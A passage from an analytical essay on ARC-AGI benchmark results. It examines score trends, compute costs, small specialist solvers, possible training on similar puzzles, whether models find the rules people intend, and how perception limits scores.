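These models may still use a loop of some kind. A reasoning model already checks and revises its work in its own text. ARC Prize quotes an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that a solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and tries another arrangement. ARC Prize also expected companies to build refinement loops into their hosted systems, where customers would see only the final answer. Outsiders can't rule out such loops in GPT-5.5 or GPT-6.2.

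A hidden loop is less plausible for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a Chinese model that anyone can download. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a score of 61.4% at four cents per task, seven points more than Poetiq's system at less than a hundredth of the cost. Poetiq's loop cost about 37 times as much as running Gemini once. If DeepSeek's four cents covered a loop of that size, each pass would cost about a tenth of a cent.

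### Did other tests predict the rise?

ARC-AGI-1 is the closest test to compare with. Suppose solving an ARC-AGI-2 task is like solving five ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row, where one failure makes the whole answer wrong. A model that solves 80% of ARC-AGI-1 should then solve 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of ARC-AGI-2. The table compares this prediction with the actual scores.

| Model | Reported | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, predicted | ARC-AGI-2, actual |
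|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | May 2025 | 53.0% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 80.0% | 33% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | 61% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 70% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 88% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | 56% | 61.4% |
| Beam 1.0 | October 2026 | 74.0% | 22% | 23.5% |
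| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93% | 95.8% |

The only basis for the number five is that it fits these scores, and real tasks vary too much to take the formula literally. Still, it comes within seven points for eight models from four companies over eighteen months. Beam 1.0 came out a year and a half after o3 and still scored about what its ARC-AGI-1 result implied.

If the two tests are related in this way, o3's 3% is unsurprising, because a model that fails nearly half of the simpler puzzles will almost never get through a long chain of similar steps. Small improvements in reliability would also produce large gains on ARC-AGI-2. For example, a rise from 80% to 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 goes with a rise from about a third to nearly nine tenths on ARC-AGI-2. This counts against the idea that ARC-AGI-2 demanded a further mechanism that o3 lacked altogether. But it doesn't show why models became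 more reliable, since training on coloured-grid puzzles would raise both scores together and still fit the formula.

To answer that question, we need tests unrelated to grids. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-6 Astra, which was out by October 2026, scores 166, according to Lee's note for Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a gain of 16 points in about 14 months, or roughly six points per five months.

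ARC-AGI-2 scores seem to have risen faster. They went from 37.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 85% with GPT-5.5, released five months later in April 2026. If ARC-AGI-2 had the same slope as ARC-AGI-1, which is already steep, a rise of that size would take 10 to 11 index points. Treating each task as five tasks in a row reduces this to about nine, which is still 1.5 times what the index would gain in five months at its average pace.

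Scores rose more sharply between OpenAI's own models. IntuitionLabs, an AI company that collected OpenAI's published figures, lists 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2, released about a month later. On the ARC-AGI-1 slope, that increase corresponds to nearly eight index points, about half of what the index gained in 14 months. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have been that much better at everything. OpenAI may have trained it on more puzzles of this kind, or let it reason for longer.

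The residual is therefore probably positive, but the evidence is weak. The index may have risen faster than average during those five months, and ARC-AGI-2's true slope may be steeper than this estimate. Differences of three or four points are also within the normal variation in a model's scores between subjects. For example, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A proper residual test would need an index that excludes ARC scores and a curve fitted to ARC-AGI-2.

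The other well-known composite, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, can't settle the matter because its tests change. GPT-5.5 led the index in April 2026 with 60 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in October, and the new leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The newer version does show differences between models that ARC-AGI-2 no longer shows. Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind Opus 5.5 on the index, although it had solved 91.3% of ARC-AGI-2.

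### Did test-time compute buy the scores?

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per task on ARC-AGI-1, not ARC-AGI-2, fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 for o3-preview to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute most of the fall to less parallel sampling. The o3-preview run made 1,024 attempts at each task, at about $4.50 per attempt. Dropping the repeated attempts more than accounts for the saving, since a single attempt cost less than GPT-5.2 Pro spent on a whole task.

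Models became more accurate on a modest budget. With six attempts, o3-preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 for $27 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than half as much. Costs have since fallen too far for reduced sampling to explain. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly more than o3-preview's largest run, at two cents per task, about 1/200 of the price of one o3-preview attempt.

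GPT-5.5 matched Gemini 3 Deep Think's ARC-AGI-2 score two months later at about a seventh of the cost. Vahdati and colleagues had argued that leading models narrowed the gap between the two tests only at vastly greater cost. That was a fair conclusion from the scores they had, but it doesn't hold for the cheaper models of 2026.

So the later scores came partly from longer reasoning, not from sampling on a huge scale. DeepSeek's model scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low setting, 56% at high and 61.4% at its maximum, with the same weights each time. The extra reasoning sometimes hurt, and the high setting solved at least three public tasks that the maximum setting failed. Claude Opus 5 gained only about two points from the same change, from 88.3% to 90.4%. ARC Prize notes that such gains typically level off as models think for longer.

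Scores differ more between generations of models than between settings. DeepSeek's model at its low setting beat Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model of eight months earlier, which had been allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Training must also have improved. Prices can't be used to measure how much, because they depend on a model's size, the hardware and the company's margins as well as the amount of computation, so a cheaper model may write more tokens than an expensive one.

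ARC Prize had expected that matching human efficiency would take new ideas. Measured in money, the gap closed within months. It had paid its human testers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved, while GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per task. But Chollet defined efficiency by how much practice a system needs, and cost per task doesn't count the puzzles a model may have practised on during training.

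## Whether small solvers and training on similar puzzles explain the scores

If practice on similar puzzles is enough for a high score, a system that can only solve these puzzles should be able to get one. Developers have built several such systems. The smallest have between 76,000 and 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), while large language models have billions.

### Three small networks

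The Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Posts about it drew millions of views because it reportedly solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with only 27 million parameters. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the network drafts a complete answer grid, along with a score that determines whether it stops. If it continues, it takes the draft as input and revises it. In each round, two connected parts of the network take turns, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one meant for details.

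A language model receives a puzzle's examples along with the test grid, but HRM receives only the test grid and a code for the puzzle. Its developers split each puzzle's examples into separate pairs of grids, labelled each pair with the puzzle's code and trained HRM on them. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement in later networks of this type, where a learned set of numbers attached to the code is the only link between the examples and the test grid. On the invented task about the largest shape, HRM would practise turning the first input into three 2s, the second into four 6s and the third into three 8s, each with the same code. It would then get the test grid with that code and have to produce four 7s. It would never have seen that answer, but it couldn't attempt a puzzle without first training on its examples.

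Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) builds on HRM but has a single network of 7 million parameters. It won the first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC Prize contest. For an input grid x, the network keeps a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, both stored as numbers. Each improvement step has two parts:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z)\ \ \text{(repeated } n \text{ times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

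The network f updates its notes several times, using the input, the draft and the notes so far, and then updates the draft from the notes. It repeats the whole step up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no earlier training at all. It starts each puzzle with random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and gives one answer. The method treats a puzzle as data to compress and looks for the shortest description that reproduces its grids:

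$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the solution} + \text{length of the corrections}$$

A solution that captured the rule would be shorter than one that listed every output grid separately, because the same rule produces all the outputs, including the missing one. As Chollet and colleagues explain, Liao derived a training objective that stands in for this length, so gradually adjusting the weights replaces searching through programs.

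| System | Parameters | Puzzles it trains on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | only the one it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | many, including those it will solve | 45% | 8% |
| HRM | 27 million | many, including those it will solve | 32% | 2% |

ARC Prize measured HRM's scores on hidden tasks. The other scores, including the 41% that HRM's developers reported, are for public tasks. TRM's 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is more than twice what Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the same public tasks, although Claude is far more capable in general. But all three networks did badly on ARC-AGI-2.

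### Where HRM's score came from

ARC Prize removed or replaced parts of HRM one at a time to see which mattered. The two-part design that gave HRM its name made little difference. An ordinary transformer (the standard type of network in language models) of the same size scored within about five points of HRM.

Revising the draft mattered much more. A single revision added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both were given only one round at test time.

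HRM's developers had trained it on examples from 960 puzzles, 400 of which were the evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained it on only those 400, the score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from training on the puzzles HRM was about to solve, and that practice on other puzzles helped only a little. But in that run HRM could still learn from one evaluation task how to solve another. ARC Prize guessed that a version trained on each puzzle separately would score about 21%, as CompressARC does. If that guess is right, practice on other puzzles accounted for about half of HRM's score, which is more than ARC Prize concluded.

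Practice on other puzzles can help because the puzzles share concepts. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and matched TRM's results, scoring 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. He argues that the training set contains every concept the evaluation set requires, though each puzzle combines them into its own rule.

CompressARC gives the cleanest evidence that adaptation alone can solve some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, because it has no earlier training. Its designers did build in some knowledge, such as that a recoloured puzzle is still the same puzzle. Case and Danger went further with hand-built knowledge in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, and used no neural network. They wrote detectors for core knowledge such as movement and counting, and an evolutionary search combined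 these into short programs that fit the examples. Their solver got 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks (13.3%), using 30 seconds of processor time on each. That is a higher score than any of the three small networks achieved.

### From 24% to 91% in the offline competition

NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at 20 cents per task. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. NVIDIA credits synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering.

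NVARC had a language model write new puzzles, along with code to produce their grids, and ran the code to check it. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the model that NVARC later released. It started as a small Chinese language model, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters. NVARC cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, mainly the ten colours and a few markers, so it can no longer write a word. The team then trained it on 3.26 million samples from about 105,000 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic. The released system solves a puzzle in five steps:

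1. It adds a fresh set of weights to the model and trains them on 128 rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of the puzzle's examples.
2. It presents the test grid in 16 such versions.
3. For each version, it builds answers one square at a time and drops any partial answer whose probability falls to 20% or below. Because the probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than 100%, at most four complete answers survive per version.
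4. It reverses the rotations and recolourings, then checks how probable the model finds each answer in eight new versions of the puzzle.
5. It submits the two answers that did best on a combination of that probability and the number of times the search found them.

The 2025 competition entry also contained components based on TRM. The released system averages about 29% on the semi-private tasks, so a model that can only fill in grids scores about as well as good commercial models did in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 31%.

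According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 contest was the last for ARC-AGI-2, and the grand prize would go to the top score. Yi-Chia Chen won it with 91.25% on the private tasks, and Faisal reports that three other teams passed 85%. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains Chen's method. Faisal credits the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a description that could fit many different systems.

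Systems that run offline are no longer necessarily small or specialised. Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the same contest, also ran general reasoning models on its computers. One was Qwen3.8-27B, which generates tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. They capped the length of its reasoning, gave every test grid one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a Python program after each answer. If the program reproduced the puzzle's examples, its output could serve as the second answer. Together with some further training, these changes raised the model's score from 27% to 44%.

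Nguyen and Trinh's best entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters made up of many small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any one token. They deleted over 40% of the experts, which left enough memory to work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking programs, the model scored 57%.

| Solver | Type | ARC-AGI-2 score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
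| NVARC, 2025 | puzzle specialist, 4 billion parameters or fewer | 24.0% | private |
| Case and Danger's search combined with NVARC | puzzle specialists | 31.5% | competition leaderboard |
| Model trained from scratch, 2026 | 76 million parameters | 35.7% | semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-27B | general reasoning model | 44.0% | semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | general reasoning model | 56.7% | semi-private |
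| Chen, 2026 | not reported | 91.25% | private |

The 76-million-parameter specialist came within two points of Claude Opus 4.5, the best verified commercial model of early December 2025, although it is far too small to hold much general knowledge. Faisal gives its score but not its training data.

### Leaked answers, a familiar format and dense practice

In December 2025 ARC Prize argued that training could inflate a model's score even if no hidden task had leaked. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on many public puzzles may do well on the hidden ones without being able to adapt to anything less familiar. ARC Prize believed this was happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it couldn't tell whether companies were doing it on purpose.

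Its evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In ARC's files, each digit from 0 to 9 stands for a colour, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's instructions to the model mentioned neither ARC nor colours, and the grids contained only digits. Yet the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and later called 6 magenta. A model guessing at random from ARC's ten colours would get both right once in 90 tries on average.

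This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public tasks are online. It shows that Gemini was familiar with the format, but knowing that 3 means green doesn't help find a puzzle's rule. We also can't tell from one phrase how much Gemini trained on such puzzles or how many points that training added.

Leaked answers would be a more serious problem, but the evidence is mostly against a leak. A model usually scores far higher on tasks it has trained on than on others. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (Talley, Adekunle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model scored 96.1% on the public training tasks but 21.7% on the evaluation tasks. ARC Prize never sends the private tasks to hosted models, so Chen's solver can't have benefited from a leak through them.

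Commercial models take only the semi-private test, which could have leaked. However, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in ARC Prize's results all score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They probably all fail the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are ambiguous. Models that had memorised the answers should have got those tasks right too.

Training on many similar puzzles is the most plausible of the three concerns, because it is easy to arrange. A developer can have one model write puzzles and another solve them, keep only the solutions that a program confirms, train on those and repeat. With enough rounds, the training puzzles might include something close to almost any rule that ARC Prize's designers would think of. Both o3-preview and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, most of which are also in ARC-AGI-2's public training set.

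Whether dense practice works depends on the puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a generator that produced 12,000 rules and about 96,000 tasks. It admitted a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others, and a task only if its examples ruled out the most similar rules. They then trained NVARC's released model further on different mixtures:

| Further training | Average score on the semi-private tasks |
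|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| Public ARC tasks | 31.7% |
| Public ARC tasks and the full synthetic collection | 28.6% |

The public tasks, fewer than 2,000 puzzle records, added nearly three points. The synthetic tasks added nothing and may have cancelled that gain, although scores vary by about two points between identical runs. The synthetic puzzles differed from ARC's in that every input had a colour key along its edge, 84% of outputs were smaller than their inputs (against 23% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks), and no task had several interacting rules.

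So even a large set of training puzzles has to resemble the hidden ones. The public tasks do, because the same designers made both. This fits ARC Prize's argument, but the gain was small, perhaps because the model had already trained on millions of samples. A company with stronger models could also generate more realistic puzzles than Nguyen and Trinh did.

Their work with Qwen3.8-27B is a better guide to general models. They trained it further on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but found that most of its improvement came from how they ran it. ARC Prize had already measured the original model at 42.4% without a time limit, close to their 44%. The small amount of extra training therefore did little for this reasoning model, perhaps because its developer, Alibaba, had already given it plenty of similar training.

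### What a specialist's success implies

Specialist solvers, which lack general ability, can solve about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 36% of ARC-AGI-2. A score in that range is therefore poor evidence of general ability unless we know something about the system that produced it.

Chen's result would show that a specialist can reach 90% if his solver knew only about puzzles. But he may have built on a general model, since contestants could use open reasoning models and Nguyen and Trinh's best one scored well above any of the specialists in the table.

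A specialized solver's success also doesn't show how a general model got its score, just as a calculator passing an arithmetic exam doesn't show how a pupil passed it. The two kinds of system seem to solve the puzzles differently. NVARC, TRM and HRM all train on a puzzle's examples before they can answer, while a commercial model reads the examples and answers with its weights unchanged. The commercial models' ARC-AGI scores also rise and fall with their scores on tests that don't involve grids, which practice on grids wouldn't explain.

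Training on similar puzzles could still have raised the commercial models' scores, which would help explain why their ARC-AGI-2 results seem to have improved faster than their general ability. On this evidence, the training is more likely to have made the scores rise sooner than to have caused the whole rise.

### Fair controls

Measuring the effect of practice requires puzzles that people find as hard as ARC's but that differ from them in a known way. One option is to recode hidden ARC puzzles, for example by replacing the digits with random letters. Another is to keep the grids and digits but use kinds of rules that the public tasks don't contain. Comparing scores on the two would separate the effect of practice with ARC's format from the effect of practice with its rules.

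| If the scores come mainly from | Recoded puzzles | New kinds of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | scores fall | scores fall |
| A familiar format | scores fall | scores hold up |
| Dense practice on similar tasks | scores mostly hold up | scores fall |
| General ability | scores hold up | scores hold up |

Recoding alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that had practised on similar rules would still recognise them in a different alphabet.

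Nguyen and Trinh came close to running the second control by testing their models on 30 synthetic tasks whose rules they had kept out of training. The meaning of each colour changed from one example to the next, so ARC's colour code didn't help. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B trained on ARC puzzles solved three to five of the 30. The same models solved 30 to 33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test grids in single attempts, so one would expect them to solve nine or ten of the synthetic tasks if the two sets were equally hard. The gap looks like an effect of unfamiliar rules, but the synthetic puzzles were also nearly twice as long, and nobody checked whether people could solve them.

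NVARC's specialist did no worse on the unfamiliar puzzles. With test-time training, it solved 6 of the 30, compared with 3 of 18 public test grids. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a system that trains on each puzzle's own examples depends less on having practised similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 changes the format far more, and models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores can score very differently on it. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 84% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on static grids might explain why Inkling did so much worse on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration and memory, so a model could fail them even if it had solved the grids by abstraction.

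## Whether models find the rules people find

A correct grid shows only that a solver's rule worked on one test grid, and several rules may do that. In the invented task about the largest shape, the rule "use the highest even digit" also fits all three examples, but only because the digits chosen as colour codes for the outputs happen to be 2, 6 and 8. The rule fails on the test grid, which contains only 1s and 7s. If the designer had used 4 instead of 7 there, the rule would have given the right colour.

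### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by asking models to state their rule as well as give the answer grid. They used ConceptARC, which has 480 puzzles in ARC's format that are meant to be easy for people, with 30 for each of 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each model had one attempt per puzzle, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures.

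| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 76% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 55% | 5% | 7% |
| People | | | 73% | |

Claude would have scored 73% instead of 60% if the scoring had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. GPT-4o, a base model, scored 15% with digits, so reasoning models outperformed base models even on these easy puzzles.

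The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, which used the idea the puzzle was built around, and unintended rules, which fitted every example in some other way. The table covers only correct answers given when the models read the puzzles as digits and could run Python.

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
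| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with 7% of people's. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects, but Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the first two. Another requires finding the bottom shape in an overlapping stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which worked there but would fail on a similar stack with denser shapes. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes far more often than the models' rules, which referred more to cells, rows and values.

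A model might not have used the rule it stated, but the stated rules matched the grids in over 90% of cases. Sorting the rules into categories takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. The results are more reliable as averages than for single puzzles, because a model's rule fell into the same category in all three repeat runs only about 55% of the time.

Combining the two tables gives a fairer comparison with people. o3 solved 55% of all puzzles with the intended rule, well below its score of 76%. People solved between 54% and 68% that way, depending on how many of the unclear rules were in fact intended. People were probably ahead, but by less than one might infer from the 27% and 7%.

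The shortcuts also lowered o3's score. Just over half of its wrong answers came from unintended rules that fitted every example. By these figures, o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it had the intended rule and about 55% of the time with an unintended one.

One objection is that the models read digits while the people saw colours. A model that receives only numbers could reasonably guess a rule about their order, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would do the same. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that people credited models with humanlike abstraction because of their high scores in the digit format.

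They also ran a small version of the recoding control, replacing the ten digits in the public evaluation tasks with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting on ARC's usual digits. That is plausible, but the symbols also remove a legitimate hint, since 0 suggests an empty square. GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its ability there didn't depend on the digits.

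### Newer models and harder checks

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules of earlier models only. Two studies from autumn 2026 use other methods to test whether newer models have grasped a rule. *PotARCin*, by three of the same researchers, adds five exercises to each of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The model has to write a program for the rule, judge which of five pairs of grids obey it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89% of the original tasks but passed all five exercises on only 21 to 58%.

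Some of that drop occurs because a model has to succeed five times instead of once, and some is ordinary unreliability. On 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, rerunning the five exercises exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while running a single exercise five times exposed one in 20.2%. Most of these failures would therefore have turned up without varying the exercise. More tellingly, models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave an answer that broke it in another exercise. A person might do that too, but the study has no human scores for the five exercises.

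In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) kept the usual exercise but gave each rule ten test grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 ideas and checked them by hand. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been spread evenly across puzzles, it would have got all ten right in about 1% of them, so it had evidently mastered some rules. In most puzzles, though, it either had a rule that worked only some of the time or made mistakes applying the right one. It did best on finding centres (83%) and much worse on counting (33%) and on telling same from different (36%).

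The researchers also examined the model's internal state after it had read the examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar states. At the layer where the effect was strongest, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell to 72% when they compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike. Qwen therefore seems to form some abstractions that apply across puzzles, though these correspond more closely to operations than to ideas such as "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses these states to find its answers.

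### Whether models could read the grids

When the models in the ConceptARC study worked from images, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. With Python, o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. Gemini's figures were 24% and 6%. Many of the errors came from misjudging a grid's size, putting an object slightly out of place or confusing colours. A score based only on grids therefore understated these models' ability at abstraction.

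ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits. This avoids problems with images, but squares that are adjacent in a column may end up 60 tokens apart in the text, while those adjacent in a row stay together. Days after o3's announcement, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, argued in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that this separation accounted for much of the earlier failure.

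He sorted the 400 public tasks that OpenAI's model had attempted by the total number of squares in their examples. Models before o3 solved many of the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 squares. The preview version of o3 could handle tasks with up to perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,000 squares, so a model that learned to handle that size would suddenly be able to attempt most of the test. People's success hardly depended on size. On the evaluation tasks, LeGris and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between a task's difficulty for people and the size of its output grid.

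Larger puzzles might still need more reasoning, so Bober-Irizar enlarged some without changing their rules. He took 39 tasks that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved on its first try, and doubled every row and column. The model solved 8 of the enlarged versions. Chance explains some of the drop, since o1-mini had failed 18 of 57 tasks it had solved in an earlier test, but here it failed 31 of 39, a much larger share.

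This is strong evidence that length matters, but the problem may not be perception. The enlarged grids have four times as many squares to write as well as to read, so a model that read the examples perfectly would still have four times as many chances to write a wrong square. Bober-Irizar himself noticed cases where o3 used the right approach but skipped a row.

A two-stage test separates reading from reasoning more directly. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first had a model describe each picture separately in words. A model then received the descriptions along with the pictures and had to find the rule. Because the describing model never saw two pictures together, it couldn't include the rule in a description. For the third example of the largest-shape task, it might write "two separate pairs of 5s and a column of three 8s". This makes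 the shapes easier to compare but doesn't reveal that the largest one matters. If the descriptions raise the score, some of the model's errors without them came from poor reading.

The researchers used three simpler tests in ARC's style. Mini-ARC has small grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver judges whether a drawing shares a concept with a set of others, and in ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

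| Test | Model that finds the rule | Model that describes | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 35% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 22% | 83% |

In the last row, GPT-4o scored 93% on ACRE by itself, and the much weaker LLaVA came close when given GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures. The two models therefore differed on ACRE mostly in how well they perceived the pictures.

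Mini-ARC is the closest to ARC-AGI, and the result there is less clear. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 tasks and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. Descriptions cut the perception errors from 39 to 24. In effect, 7 of those 15 tasks became correct answers and 8 became reasoning errors. Counting only the first mistake had hidden these reasoning problems, so better vision would not necessarily fix all of the failures, about 80%, that the researchers attribute to perception.

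The descriptions may also help with more than vision, because writing them gives GPT-4o extra computation before it answers, and the instructions told it to look for features such as objects, colours and shapes. Dividing a grid into objects is part of the core knowledge that Chollet meant ARC to draw on, and choosing the right division can be a large part of finding the rule. Someone who thinks models lack abstraction could therefore count a failure to divide the grid correctly as a failure of abstraction.

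Newer models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeats and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. This difference is consistent with models failing to take in some visual details, because more reasoning can't recover a detail the model never registered. The 73% is harder to interpret because it depends on how many of the questions were visual, and the researchers chose questions partly because a model's failure on them would be surprising.

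Models do at least as well as people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people on every type of spatial question about real scenes, although people and models answered different subsets of the questions. ARC Prize says that perception did not limit scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### The mistakes people make

People also miss many ARC tasks, so a model's failures matter most where they differ from people's. LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers on ARC-AGI-1 with those of two 2024 systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Greenblatt's GPT-4o system. By some measures, people made cruder mistakes. On the evaluation tasks, 27% of people's wrong answers had the wrong height or width, compared with 10% of Claude's and 8% of the GPT-4o system's. About 9% of people's errors were copies of a grid they had been shown, compared with 2% of Claude's and 4% of the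 GPT-4o system's.

When people and machines gave wrong answers with the right grid size, both got about 19% of the squares wrong. But their mistakes were in different places, and a person's wrong answer differed from a machine's on the same task in about 25% of squares.

People's mistakes also tend to follow a pattern. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found that many people arrive at the same wrong answer, and that some redo their work and reach it again. Earlier work on ConceptARC found that people's errors often reflected a partial grasp of the rule. This may be why *PotARCin* found that models had particular trouble rejecting people's wrong answers. On its 50 new puzzles, models accepted between 47% and 71% of people's wrong answers as valid, but at most 23% of the wrong answers produced by altering a correct program.

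A second attempt helped people more than it helped the models. People's average on the evaluation tasks rose from 48% to 60%, while Claude gained about one point and the GPT-4o system about four. LeGris and colleagues took this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. But the comparison favours people, because they were told their first answer was wrong before they tried again, while the GPT-4o system chose its answers at the same time, by vote.

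### What this means for the two views

If models failed because they couldn't keep track of large grids, their low scores reflected a real weakness specific to this kind of material and weren't evidence that they lacked abstraction. That helps the general-factor view explain why ARC-AGI-1 scores lagged behind those on other tests. It may also explain why ARC-AGI-1 scores rose so steeply, since most of the tasks are about the same size.

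But reading can't have been the whole problem. GPT-4o solved only 20% of Mini-ARC's small-grid puzzles even with descriptions, and many of its remaining errors were in reasoning. A defender of the missing-ingredient view can also point out that o3 scored five times as high as GPT-4o on ConceptARC's easy puzzles when both read the same digits. Some of that gain may have come from long reasoning allowing o3 to read more carefully, but o3 also had to find the rules.

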